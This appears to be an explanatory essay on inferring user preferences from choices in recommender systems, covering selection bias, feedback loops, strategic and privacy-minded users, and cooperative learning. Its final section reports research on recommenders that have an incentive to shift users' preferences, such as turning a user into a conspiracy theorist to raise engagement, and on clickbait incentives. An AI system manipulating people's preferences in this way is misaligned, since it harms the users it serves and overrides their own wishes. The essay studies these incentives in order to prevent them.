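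What people believe about a ranking may also matter. Joachims and colleagues mention trust bias, where an item's position affects how relevant people think it is. A person who knows that software put a post first may take that as a recommendation, while someone who thinks the feed is chronological has no reason to. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that most corrections combine all such effects into one number. If so, a platform may be applying the same correction to people with different beliefs about the ranking.

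#### Items that the platform never showed

Weighting fails for an item that nobody had a chance to see, because its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to multiply. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) studies this problem in lists that show only a few items, as most recommendation lists do.

They suggest that the platform vary its lists at random and divide each click by the item's overall chance of being seen. If an item appears in one list out of ten, and everyone who gets that list looks at it, each click on it counts ten times. They prove that this removes the bias as long as every relevant item has some chance of appearing. In their simulations, a program that learned from lists of five items ended up as good as one that learned from complete rankings.

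This works for a search engine with a few hundred candidate results, but it is much less practical for a platform with hundreds of millions of videos. If a video has a one in a million chance of appearing, a single click on it would have to count a million times, so one accidental click could outweigh everything else the platform knows about a viewer. Collecting information this way also hurts both the platform and its users, because random lists are worse.

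A platform can still guess about B from similar videos, or from people with similar histories. These guesses are often good, but they rest on an assumption about what this viewer has in common with others, and the platform can't confirm that assumption from the viewer's own clicks until it shows them B.

#### Comparing people who saw different things

Complete records can still mislead a learner that pools data from many users. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food delivery app in a city where half the customers prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. A sushi restaurant and a pizzeria are already on the app. Then an expensive sushi restaurant joins, and nobody ever orders from it. The app shows the new restaurant to 90% of sushi lovers, who seem most likely to be interested, and 10% of pizza lovers.

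In the log, people who saw only the two older restaurants chose sushi 10% of the time, while people who saw all three chose it 90% of the time. The app had sorted customers by taste before they chose, and every customer ordered their favourite food. The expensive restaurant influenced nobody, but an analyst who didn't know about the sorting might conclude that it makes the ordinary one look like good value. Wang proves that perfectly rational people could produce any pattern of choices if a platform assigned their options in the right way.

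A remedy is to weight the choices from each set of options by the share of people who saw that set. Half the customers saw each list, so the share who prefer ordinary sushi to pizza is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90%, or 50%. Usually the data give only a range. For instance, if everyone had seen all three restaurants, between 45% and 50% would have chosen ordinary sushi, because 5% of customers chose it without seeing the newcomer and might have preferred the newcomer.

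### People who think they have seen everything

So far, what the person knows has made little difference to what a careful learner can infer from a pick. It matters more when the person does nothing. People who know that a feed leaves things out can search for more, visit a friend's page or go to another site. If they don't, that is some evidence that they are content with the feed. Someone who thinks the feed is complete has no reason to look elsewhere, even if they find it unsatisfying.

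To see how much this matters under the same two hypotheses, suppose the viewer could open a full list of videos, but the effort of opening it would subtract 1 from the value of the result. Under hypothesis 1, the list has nothing better than A, so opening it yields 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 2 for staying put. Under hypothesis 2, the list has B, so opening it yields 4 − 1 = 3. If the viewer knows roughly what the list contains, the noisy-choice model puts the probability of staying at 0.73 under hypothesis 1 and 0.27 under hypothesis 2. If the viewer stays, the probability of hypothesis 1 therefore rises from 50% to 73%.

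But a viewer who thinks that A and C are all there is will stay under either hypothesis, so the probability should remain at 50%. A learner that treats this viewer as informed makes another choice-set error, because it assumes the viewer considered searching. The display log can't reveal this error because it records only what was on the screen, and the viewer's mistake is about what else exists.

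Most people fall between these cases. They may know that an algorithm chose their options but not what it left out. If they don't look further, that is only weak evidence that they prefer what they were shown. The people in the Facebook study who had assumed that certain friends never posted were closer to knowing nothing about the selection. They had no reason to check those friends' pages, and a learner could easily have interpreted the lack of visits as a lack of interest.

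Researchers don't seem to have measured directly how much more people search once they learn that their options were selected. Most people in the Facebook study's follow-up said they had started trying to influence their feeds, which suggests that they hadn't done so earlier partly because they didn't know about the selection. But most were no less satisfied than before, so inaction isn't a sign of hidden dissatisfaction.

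Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't entirely solve the problem. A viewer who gives the feed four stars out of five is comparing it with what they think is available, and might give it two after seeing B.

### Training on choices that the system arranged

Mistakes about the options can also last a long time, because the learner decides what to show next. After one pick, the learner that wrongly counted B among the options values B at 0.13 × 4, or about 0.5, and A at 2. It therefore keeps showing A and never makes the one observation that could correct its mistake. With the correct 50/50 probabilities, B would have an expected value of 2, the same as A, and the learner would have good reason to try it.

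A feedback loop forms when a system trains on people's choices, uses what it has learned to select their next options, and then trains on the choices they make from those. Companies don't usually publish the data needed to study such loops over years, so researchers simulate them.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers across 1,448 kinds of product as the starting point for a simulation of two years of shopping. Each simulated purchase had a fixed chance, which the team calls the adoption rate, of coming from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, the customer chose from a separate set of products they were aware of. Every month, the team retrained the recommendation software on the purchases so far.

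The team used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally purchases were spread across products. It is 0 if every product sells equally well and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. With one recommendation method, SpectralCF, it was 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. In one sample of products, purchases of coffee, the bestseller, rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86% when the team raised the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8. Someone who looked only at the sales figures might conclude that customers had lost interest in electrical outlets.

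A person who mistakes the recommended list for everything on offer is, in effect, a customer with an adoption rate of 1. The simulation suggests that this mistake would strengthen the loop, although it doesn't model anyone's beliefs.

The effect depends heavily on the software and the product. With music listening data from Last.fm, the same methods changed overall concentration only slightly. In the team's earlier *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), one method more than doubled the similarity between customers' purchases, while the most accurate method tested reduced it by up to a third.

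The simulated customers are also designed to favor popular products. When they choose for themselves, 40% of the products they consider are the ones most popular with all customers. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the customers. Individual customers' purchases became less varied over time at every adoption rate, so the recommendations can't fully explain that trend.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) studies this problem more directly, using a simulation. As *T-RECS* (2021) explains, each item in the simulation has a true utility for each user, so the researchers could compare the system's recommendations with ideal ones that matched users' real preferences. Training the system on choices it had influenced made users behave more alike than ideal recommendations would have, with no benefit to them. The growing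 similarity in this simulation therefore wasn't a sign that the system had discovered what people had in common.

#### Who loses when the measurements are poor

Even a system designed only to give people what they like can neglect minority tastes if it measures preferences badly. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) models a population with two groups, each of which likes one kind of content. The system gets a noisy signal of which group a person belongs to and makes its best guess.

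If the noise is the same for both groups, the minority's content never gets a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of users, and usually gets a smaller one. When the signal is unclear, the safest guess is that the person belongs to the larger group. Suppose the minority is 10% of users. If the typical error in the signal is half the distance between the two groups' averages, Haupt's formula gives minority content about 6% of recommendations, and fewer than half of the minority receive what they like. If the error is as large as that distance, minority content gets less than 1% of recommendations.

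With uneven noise, minority content can make up anywhere from none of what the system shows to twice the minority's share of users. It reaches 20% in this example if the system identifies every minority user correctly but misclassifies an equal number of majority users as minority. The system then shows minority content to everyone in the mixed group, half of whom would have preferred something else.

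Haupt takes the noise as given. If it comes from the selection of options, it probably differs between groups, and probably not in the minority's favour. In the model, minority content does well only if the system measures minority tastes more accurately than majority ones. A feed that rarely shows a kind of content collects few clicks on it, so its estimates are likely to be least accurate for the people who would have chosen that content.

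## How choices change when people know they are being learned from

People's choices might be easier to interpret when they don't know that a feed learns from them, although their inaction is hard to interpret when they don't know that the feed leaves things out. A listener who thinks nobody is keeping track will usually skip a song because they don't want to hear it. If they know that each skip affects what comes next, they may skip a song they enjoy or sit through one they dislike to change what the system plays later, which researchers call strategic behaviour.

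There is good evidence that people behave strategically when they know software is learning from their choices. If this is common, a company that explains its software to users might get worse data than one that doesn't. But this doesn't mean that companies learn more from people who don't know.

### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe two ways of using a feed. Let U(Z, B) be what a user gets from responding to an item Z with behaviour B, such as watching a video to the end. A naive user chooses whichever behaviour makes U(Z, B) largest for the item in front of them. A strategic user expects T items in all and tries to maximise the expected total:

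E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Later items depend on what the user does now, so a strategic user needs some belief about how the algorithm works. That belief affects their behaviour whether or not it is true.

Suppose a feed shows someone a cat video that is worth 3 to them if they watch it and 0 if they skip it. If they watch, they expect the next five videos to be about cats too, and to be worth only 1 each because they will soon get bored of cats. If they skip, they expect a mixture worth 2 each. A naive user considers only the current video and watches it, while a strategic user compares 3 + 5 × 1 = 8 with 0 + 5 × 2 = 10 and skips. If the strategic user thought the feed learned only from likes, they would watch the video without liking it and expect 3 + 5 × 2 = 13.

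This person's tastes haven't changed, but a learner using the noisy-choice model would take the skip as evidence that they dislike cats. Someone who doesn't know they are being learned from can't make these calculations, so their response depends only on the video, as the model assumes. This is the best reason to think that behaviour is more informative when people are unaware of the learner.

### The music-player experiment

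To test whether people behave strategically, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random from 196 hits, regardless of what the participant did, which ruled out the feedback loops that real services create.

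At the start, half of the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study would use their behaviour to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers also randomly divided participants into three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third was told nothing about this. Combined with the two study descriptions, this made six groups.

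People told that likes mattered liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time mattered. Compared with giving people no information, the first message increased the average by about 2.9 songs and the second reduced it by about 3.0.

People who expected personal recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 more clicks on other controls such as pause. They spent less time on each song, so they seem to have given up some enjoyment to provide more feedback.

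#### Were participants just doing what the researchers wanted?

Participants in experiments often try to be helpful, and telling them that likes count is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results. People who read the message about listening time used likes less, though it didn't mention them. Nobody read both descriptions of the study, so participants couldn't easily guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that no message had mentioned, and it mostly led younger participants to skip more and older ones to use the buttons more.

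This is fairly convincing evidence that the promise of recommendations had a real effect. The evidence is weaker for the messages about the algorithm, because people told that listening time matters might conclude that the researchers don't need likes.

The researchers also found no strong evidence that the message about likes had more effect on people who expected recommendations. This fits the strategic model badly, because if people press "like" to improve their own recommendations, the message should matter more to those who expect to get some. People who expected none may have been acting out of habit, since the instructions told them to behave as they would on a service like Spotify.

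The experiment also had no group that was unaware of being learned from, because all the participants knew that the researchers would use their behaviour to study musical taste. The results show that people respond to details about how the learning works and who benefits, but not how much they change their behaviour when they first find out that they are being learned from.

Even so, the results are a problem for any company that treats likes as a measure of enjoyment. A one-sentence explanation changed the number of likes a great deal, even though the songs were the same. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could even get more clicks because people like its suggestions less and are trying to correct it.

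### When people know they are training an AI

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) compared people who knew their choices would train an AI with people who didn't. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Some participants were told that their answers would train an AI to make proposals, and others were not.

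In all five experiments, people who knew they were training an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. In the game, they could do this only by rejecting unfair offers, which cost them money. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university.

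The change also lasted. Government Technology reports that participants came back two or three days later and played as they had in the first session, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. The first session had taken only about five minutes. If this happens elsewhere, a company can't recover people's original behaviour just by ending the training, because they may have formed a habit.

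*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments, in which the AI learned how to respond to offers. Participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have made them more money, both at the time and later, when some of them would be making offers to the AI. They therefore weren't simply trying to get more for themselves. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people were relying more on intuition than on calculation, although someone could also reject an unfair offer after thinking carefully about what is right.

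Whether this change in behavior counts as a distortion depends on what the AI is meant to learn. Someone who rejects an offer of two dollars out of ten while training an AI might accept the same offer when nobody is learning from them. The rejection would then be a poor predictor of what they usually accept, but it might still show how they think an AI should treat people.

### How people steer their feeds

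At the end of the music experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it in daily life. About 47% clearly described strategic behaviour. This figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions and the share varied widely between them. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it.

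The answers show how much the meaning of a like can vary. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs up to get more punk music. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs up from a song they liked to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. One person clicked "like" on things they disliked and "dislike" on things they enjoyed, and sometimes left videos playing in an empty room, all to stay unpredictable.

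In the Blink-182 case, the thumbs up misrepresented the person's opinion of the song but correctly indicated that they liked the genre, which an honest reaction to the song would have hidden. Software that used the rating to predict which songs they enjoy would make a mistake, but it would do quite well if it used the rating to find them new music.

People also use ordinary actions to tell a system what they want. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. To influence their feeds, 20 had ignored or swiped past posts, 19 had searched for something, and 14 had deliberately clicked on posts. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to another when unhappy with the feed. Most interviewees were 25 or younger and all were active users, so the numbers don't show how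 common such behaviour is in general.

A swipe looks the same in a platform's log whether someone means it as a message or just wants the next video. People may also have reasons unrelated to their own tastes. One interviewee avoided the "Not interested" button because she thought that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. Another searched for something new when her feed became overwhelming. The platform would probably record the search as a new interest, although she mainly wanted less of what she already had.

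Their attempts didn't always work. One interviewee had been a fan of the anime series *Haikyuu!!* and had searched for it many times. When they moved on to another series, they searched for that one too, but *Haikyuu!!* kept filling their feed. Three people turned off personalisation altogether, then turned it back on because the posts had become much less relevant.

#### Changing what other people see

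Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people online. Sixty-eight had interacted with something to influence their own recommendations, and 62 had avoided interacting with something for that reason. Thirty-two had tried to influence what other people saw. One had ignored a sensational news post on Facebook to avoid helping spread misinformation. That person may have cared a great deal about the subject, but a learner would probably infer a lack of interest.

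Users sometimes organise to promote posts or books that they think an algorithm is suppressing. Fedorova and colleagues model a system that can learn only the strongest patterns in everyone's ratings. In their model, most users like popular items and a minority likes niche ones. If the minority's pattern is too weak, the system misses it and recommends popular items to everyone.

Suppose some majority users rate a niche item more highly than they honestly would. If they raise the rating too little, the system still fails to detect the minority's pattern, and if they raise it too much, the system starts to misclassify them as members of the minority. An increase between these extremes gives the minority better recommendations without making anyone's worse.

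The team tested this by simulating a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. In the simulation, 80% of the users who mainly liked the most popular young adult books added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for readers of those niche books improved significantly, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Real campaigns are unlikely to recruit 80% of such users, so the result is better evidence of what coordination could do than of its usual effect.

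The added books misrepresent the tastes of the people who add them, but they help the system make better recommendations for others. In the model, a platform that measures success by engagement also gains, because the campaign adds activity. More honest data would therefore not always improve recommendations, at least for people whose tastes the system already measures badly.

### Choices by someone who wants privacy

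Some people change their behaviour because they don't want anyone to know what they like. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who can follow one of three political blogs, a, b or c. She prefers a, but she knows that if she follows it, someone who is watching will conclude that she prefers it to the others. This would reveal her political views, so she may choose b.

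In ordinary revealed-preference theory, Alice ranks the blogs and picks the best one available. Here she ranks combinations of a blog and the information that her choice reveals. If she picks a from all three, the observer learns two comparisons, namely that she prefers a to b and a to c. Cummings and colleagues make two assumptions about how Alice ranks these combinations:

- **Monotonicity:** for any given blog, she would rather reveal less.
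- **Separability:** if she prefers a to b when both would reveal the same information, she also prefers a to b when both would reveal some other information.

Separability means that Alice has a true ranking of the blogs, which is how she would choose if the information were fixed. Cummings and colleagues prove that the observer cannot discover this ranking under these assumptions. For any ranking and any choices Alice makes, some privacy preference satisfies both assumptions and explains the choices, so she could pick b every day and still like it least.

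#### Why the assumptions don't help

Neither assumption determines Alice's choice. Picking a reveals that she prefers a to b and c, while picking b reveals that she prefers b to a and c. Monotonicity applies only when one choice reveals part of what another reveals, but each of these reveals two comparisons that the other doesn't. Separability applies only when two choices reveal the same information, which these don't. Alice can therefore prefer either combination, whatever she thinks of the blogs.

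The proof also has to show that many such choices can't contradict one another. If we draw an arrow from each combination to every combination it must beat, a contradiction would be a loop, in which a combination ends up better than itself. Monotonicity arrows lead to combinations that reveal more comparisons, and the other arrows lead to combinations that reveal the same number. No arrow leads back to revealing less, so a loop can't contain a monotonicity arrow. The other arrows can't form a loop either, because the revealed comparisons identify both the options Alice had and the one she picked, and she makes only one choice from each set of options.

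The result still holds if Alice suspects that the observer knows she cares about privacy. She may then worry that avoiding blog a will itself look suspicious. Cummings and colleagues extend the proof to any number of steps of this kind of reasoning.

#### The additive model

To get a theory that choices can contradict, Cummings and colleagues propose a more specific formula. Alice gets a value u(x) from following blog x and pays a privacy cost v(x, y) for revealing that she prefers x to y. Her total is:

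u(x) − Σ v(x, y), with the sum over every option y that she turned down

Suppose blogs a, b and c are worth 10, 8 and 5 to her. Each comparison lowers her payoff by 2 if it favours a, 0.5 if it favours b and 1 if it favours c. If she can choose only between a and b, a gives her 10 − 2 = 8 and b gives her 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so she picks a. If c is also available, a gives her 10 − 4 = 6, b gives her 8 − 1 = 7 and c gives her 5 − 2 = 3, so she picks b. Adding a blog she doesn't pick has changed her choice between the other two, which can't happen in the ordinary theory.

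In this model, such a switch means it costs her more to reveal that she prefers a to c than that she prefers b to c. This rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose adding a fourth blog, d, to each pair makes Alice switch from a to b, from b to c and from c to a. The cost of revealing a preference over d would then have to be higher for a than for b, higher for b than for c, and higher for c than for a. These can't all be true, so six choices are enough to refute the model.

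Alice's choices could refute the model, but they can't reveal her ranking of the blogs. Suppose blog a is worth only 4 to her instead of 10, but revealing that she prefers another blog to a lowers her payoff by 6 more than before. When she can choose only between a and b, her payoffs are 2 and 1.5. With all three blogs available, her payoffs from a, b and c are 0, 1 and −3. She makes the same choices as before, although a is now her least favourite blog. The same adjustment works for any choices that fit the model. Cummings and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate the model's parameters from data, but to recover the ranking, researchers would also need to put some limit on how much people mind what their choices reveal.

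#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes what an observer can rule out without further assumptions. It doesn't show that privacy affects most choices, or that choices are uninformative when people know they are being watched. Someone choosing between tomato soup and mushroom soup, for example, probably doesn't mind who finds out. Even a rough limit on how much privacy matters to someone helps the observer learn from their choices. If privacy can change the comparison between two options by at most one point, then choosing a over b shows that, apart from privacy, a is at most one point worse than b.

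Cummings and colleagues argue that their result may explain why companies such as Google don't like to discuss their monitoring. People who don't know they are being monitored have no reason to hide anything from the company, so it can learn more from their choices using the ordinary theory. But this advantage matters mainly when people have something to hide, which is also when they are most likely to object to secret observation.

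### Choices by someone who wants to teach

Alice wants the observer to learn less about her. Many users want it to learn more about them, because better information gets them better recommendations. Researchers study this situation with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In this game, a person and a robot share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot has to learn this from what the person does, so the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal it.

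*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes between a literal person, who only tries to do well at the task, and a teaching person, who chooses actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, while a teaching-aware robot assumes the person is teaching.

In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teaching person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

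Suppose each robot starts with a probability of one half that the grass is allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability to (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or one third. The teaching-aware robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person is literal and took the pavement for no particular reason, the teaching-aware robot can be certain that the grass is forbidden when it is actually allowed.

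The table shows the robot's average error for each pairing. The error is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the robot gives to the truth, so it is zero when the robot is certain and right.

| Person | Robot | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching (H₁) | Teaching-aware (R₁) | 0 |
| Teaching (H₁) | Literal (R₀) | 0.06 |
| Literal (H₀) | Literal (R₀) | 0.17 |
| Literal (H₀) | Teaching-aware (R₁) | 0.25 |

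#### The proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in any game with a shared payoff, apart from possible ties. If U(H, R) is the payoff for a person H and a robot R, then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has three steps:

1. R₁ is the best possible response to a teaching person, so it does at least as well with H₁ as R₀ does.
2. H₁ teaches in a way that suits the literal robot, so H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
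3. R₀ is the best possible response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with H₀ as R₁ does.

The person doesn't have to be a perfect teacher. The second step requires only that teaching does no worse than acting literally.

Someone who doesn't know that a system is learning from them can't be teaching it. They may be communicating with someone else, as when they like a friend's post to be kind, but they have no reason to act in ways that inform an algorithm. If a company interprets their actions as deliberate feedback, the result is the last pairing in the table, which is the worst one. For example, a listener who doesn't know that likes matter may never press the like button, and the company may conclude that they dislike everything they hear.

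#### How real people teach

Milli and Dragan tested their theory on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away two points per tile, so there were eight possible combinations. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others learned that another person would study their route before playing, and that this person's points would be added to their own. The robots then had to work out which colours were safe.

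As the theory predicts, the teaching-aware robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. The theory also predicts that the teaching-aware robot will do better when both robots learn from people who are trying to teach. Instead, the literal robot did slightly better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the reason may be that people differ in how they teach. Only 70% of the people who were trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. An accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so the teaching model must also have been wrong about people in some other way.

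If a company doesn't know which of its users are aware that it is learning from them, it therefore seems safer to assume that they are all acting literally. It will miss some of what the aware users are trying to communicate, but that is usually a smaller mistake than seeing messages in choices that weren't meant to send any.

A company also can't solve the problem just by choosing the model that predicts behaviour best. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better than another at predicting people's actions and still be worse at inferring what they want. To adapt their example to music, suppose a service has three jazz fans and six rock fans but wrongly assumes that the two groups are equally large. One jazz fan and two rock fans play a pop song, and the others play their favourite genre.

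The first model correctly predicts that a third of each group plays pop. Combined with the wrong assumption about group sizes, this prediction gives a 50% chance that someone who plays pop is a rock fan. The second model wrongly predicts that two thirds of rock fans play pop, but it gives the correct chance, 67%, because this error happens to cancel out the error about group sizes.

### When the company has different aims

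The order that Milli and Dragan prove depends on the person and the learner wanting the same thing. The first and third steps require the robot to respond in the way that is best for both, but a company that earns money from advertising might respond in a way that is better for itself. The second step can fail too, because teaching may no longer help the person. A shopper who shows that they would pay more for shoes may be charged more, and would do better to hide it, as Alice does.

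*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a milder conflict, in which the algorithm tries to keep people engaged for as long as possible. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive one. The reflective side decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive side determines how long the engagement lasts.

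One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the person listening for longer, so the algorithm favours them. The listener can change this by refusing the songs often enough, but each refusal means giving up some enjoyment. If other users' behaviour also pushes the algorithm towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead:

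horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

Here r is how rewarding each kind of music is, and the horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead the person considers. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the horizon must be longer than 10/2 = 5. If the singer is worth 9.5, it must be longer than 20. A person who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer's songs every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending them.

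Someone who doesn't know that the system is learning is in a similar position, since they have no reason to refuse a song for the sake of later ones. Their behaviour is naive in Cen and colleagues' sense, but not necessarily a good guide to what they want. In this example, only people who know about the learning and plan ahead show that they would prefer calm music. The case for learning from unaware people is strongest when their immediate reactions match their considered preferences.

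Shirali also shows that a small button for expressing disinterest can help, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose that pressing it reduces a person's utility by 1 and that people listen to calm music for half as long as they listen to the singer. The required horizon then falls from 5 to (10 − 0.5 × 8 + 1)/2 = 3.5. The exact numbers don't describe any real service, because the model assumes that people know what is good for them and that the algorithm already understands their strategies. But a separate way to object could still be useful, since without one people have to give up more of what they enjoy to make the same point.

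### When knowing helps and when it distorts

People who know how a system learns can make their feedback more informative. Suppose a listener enjoys half of the songs that a music service plays. If they know that likes affect their recommendations, they like 80% of the songs they enjoy and 5% of the others. If they don't know, they like only 20% of the songs they enjoy and 5% of the others. The probability that they enjoyed a song is then:

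| | After a like | After no like |
|---|---|---|
| Listener who knows | 94% | 17% |
| Listener who doesn't know | 80% | 46% |

The service learns more from the listener who knows what the button does, especially when that listener doesn't press it. But it has to identify which kind of listener it has. If it applies the 17% figure to someone who doesn't know, it will stop playing many songs they love.

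Awareness is more likely to distort behaviour when the subject is sensitive, when people misunderstand how the system works, or when they are trying to influence what others see. It can also distort behaviour when people expect the system to overreact. The person who skipped the cat video did so because they thought watching it would fill their feed with cats. If they had expected only one of the next five videos to be about cats, watching would have been worth 3 + 1 + 4 × 2 = 12 and skipping 10, so they would have watched it even though they knew the feed was learning from them.

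## When the system changes what people want

The person who skipped a cat video to protect their feed still liked cats. But people's tastes can change while a system is learning from their choices, and sometimes the system causes the change. The noisy-choice model can't represent this, because it treats θ, the person's preferences, as fixed.

### Three explanations for the same clicks

Here is an invented example. In her first week on a video app, a viewer clicks on 20% of the chess videos it shows her. Ten weeks later, she clicks on 60% of them. This could have happened in at least three ways:

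- The app learned her taste. She always liked chess, but at first the app showed her lessons for beginners, and now it shows her the grandmaster games she prefers.
- She changed for reasons unrelated to the app, such as a new flatmate who plays.
- The app changed her, by showing her chess every day until she began to care about it.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe this as a general problem with systems that keep retraining on their users' behaviour.

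A rise in clicks alone can't show whether more of the chess videos suit her or she has become more interested in chess. Suppose the click rate is the share of chess videos that suit her multiplied by her interest in chess, meaning the chance that she clicks on a suitable one. If the share rises from 25% to 75% while her interest stays at 0.8, the click rate goes from 20% to 60%. It also goes from 20% to 60% if the share stays at 80% while her interest rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Even if the platform knew that her interest had risen, it would have no record of what she would have come to like without the app.

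A randomised experiment could separate the explanations. Suppose the platform randomly gives new users either the ordinary app or a version without personalisation, and shows everyone the same test set of chess videos in weeks one and ten. Both groups click on 20% of the test videos in week one. In week ten, the comparison group clicks on 30% of them and the ordinary group on 50%, while the ordinary group clicks on 60% of the chess videos in its normal feed. Of the 40-point rise from 20% to 60%, 10 points would have happened without personalisation, 20 came from personalisation increasing people's interest in chess, and 10 came from the system choosing more suitable videos.

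These are averages, so the experiment couldn't show where a particular viewer's interest in chess came from. Platforms could run such experiments, but Carroll, Dragan and colleagues noted in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Preferences as a changing state

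*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics so that θ can change at every step. In this model, θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions. The next θ depends partly on the current one and partly on what the system does, so the same video can have a different reward for the same person a month later.

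To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy, π, which is its rule for choosing actions, with an imaginary policy of never doing anything, π_noop. The way a person's θ would develop under π_noop is called the natural reward evolution. Over H steps, a policy influences the person if:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

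The definition compares two probability distributions, each over the whole course of the person's preferences. Any difference between them counts as influence, so the definition covers a good piano teacher as well as a con artist.

An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. The incentive comes from the objective, so it can exist even if nobody at the company intends the influence.

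Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a conspiracy theorist if he saw them. By his current standards, showing him the first one is worth −100. After that, each further one is worth 100 to him. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him one at every step is no better after two steps (−100 + 100 = 0) but is better by 100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement implicitly have this objective.

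Shortening the system's planning horizon would protect Bob, but it creates other problems. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes users' trust in the platform later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to show it. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

#### Eight possible objectives

Satisfying the preferences a person had at the start can still harm them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. It would also change his preferences, because living as a poet would make him dislike it.

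The paper compares eight objectives and finds a flaw in each:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to make the preferences easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their initial preferences | The person may be unable to change their mind |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
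| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their preferences at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
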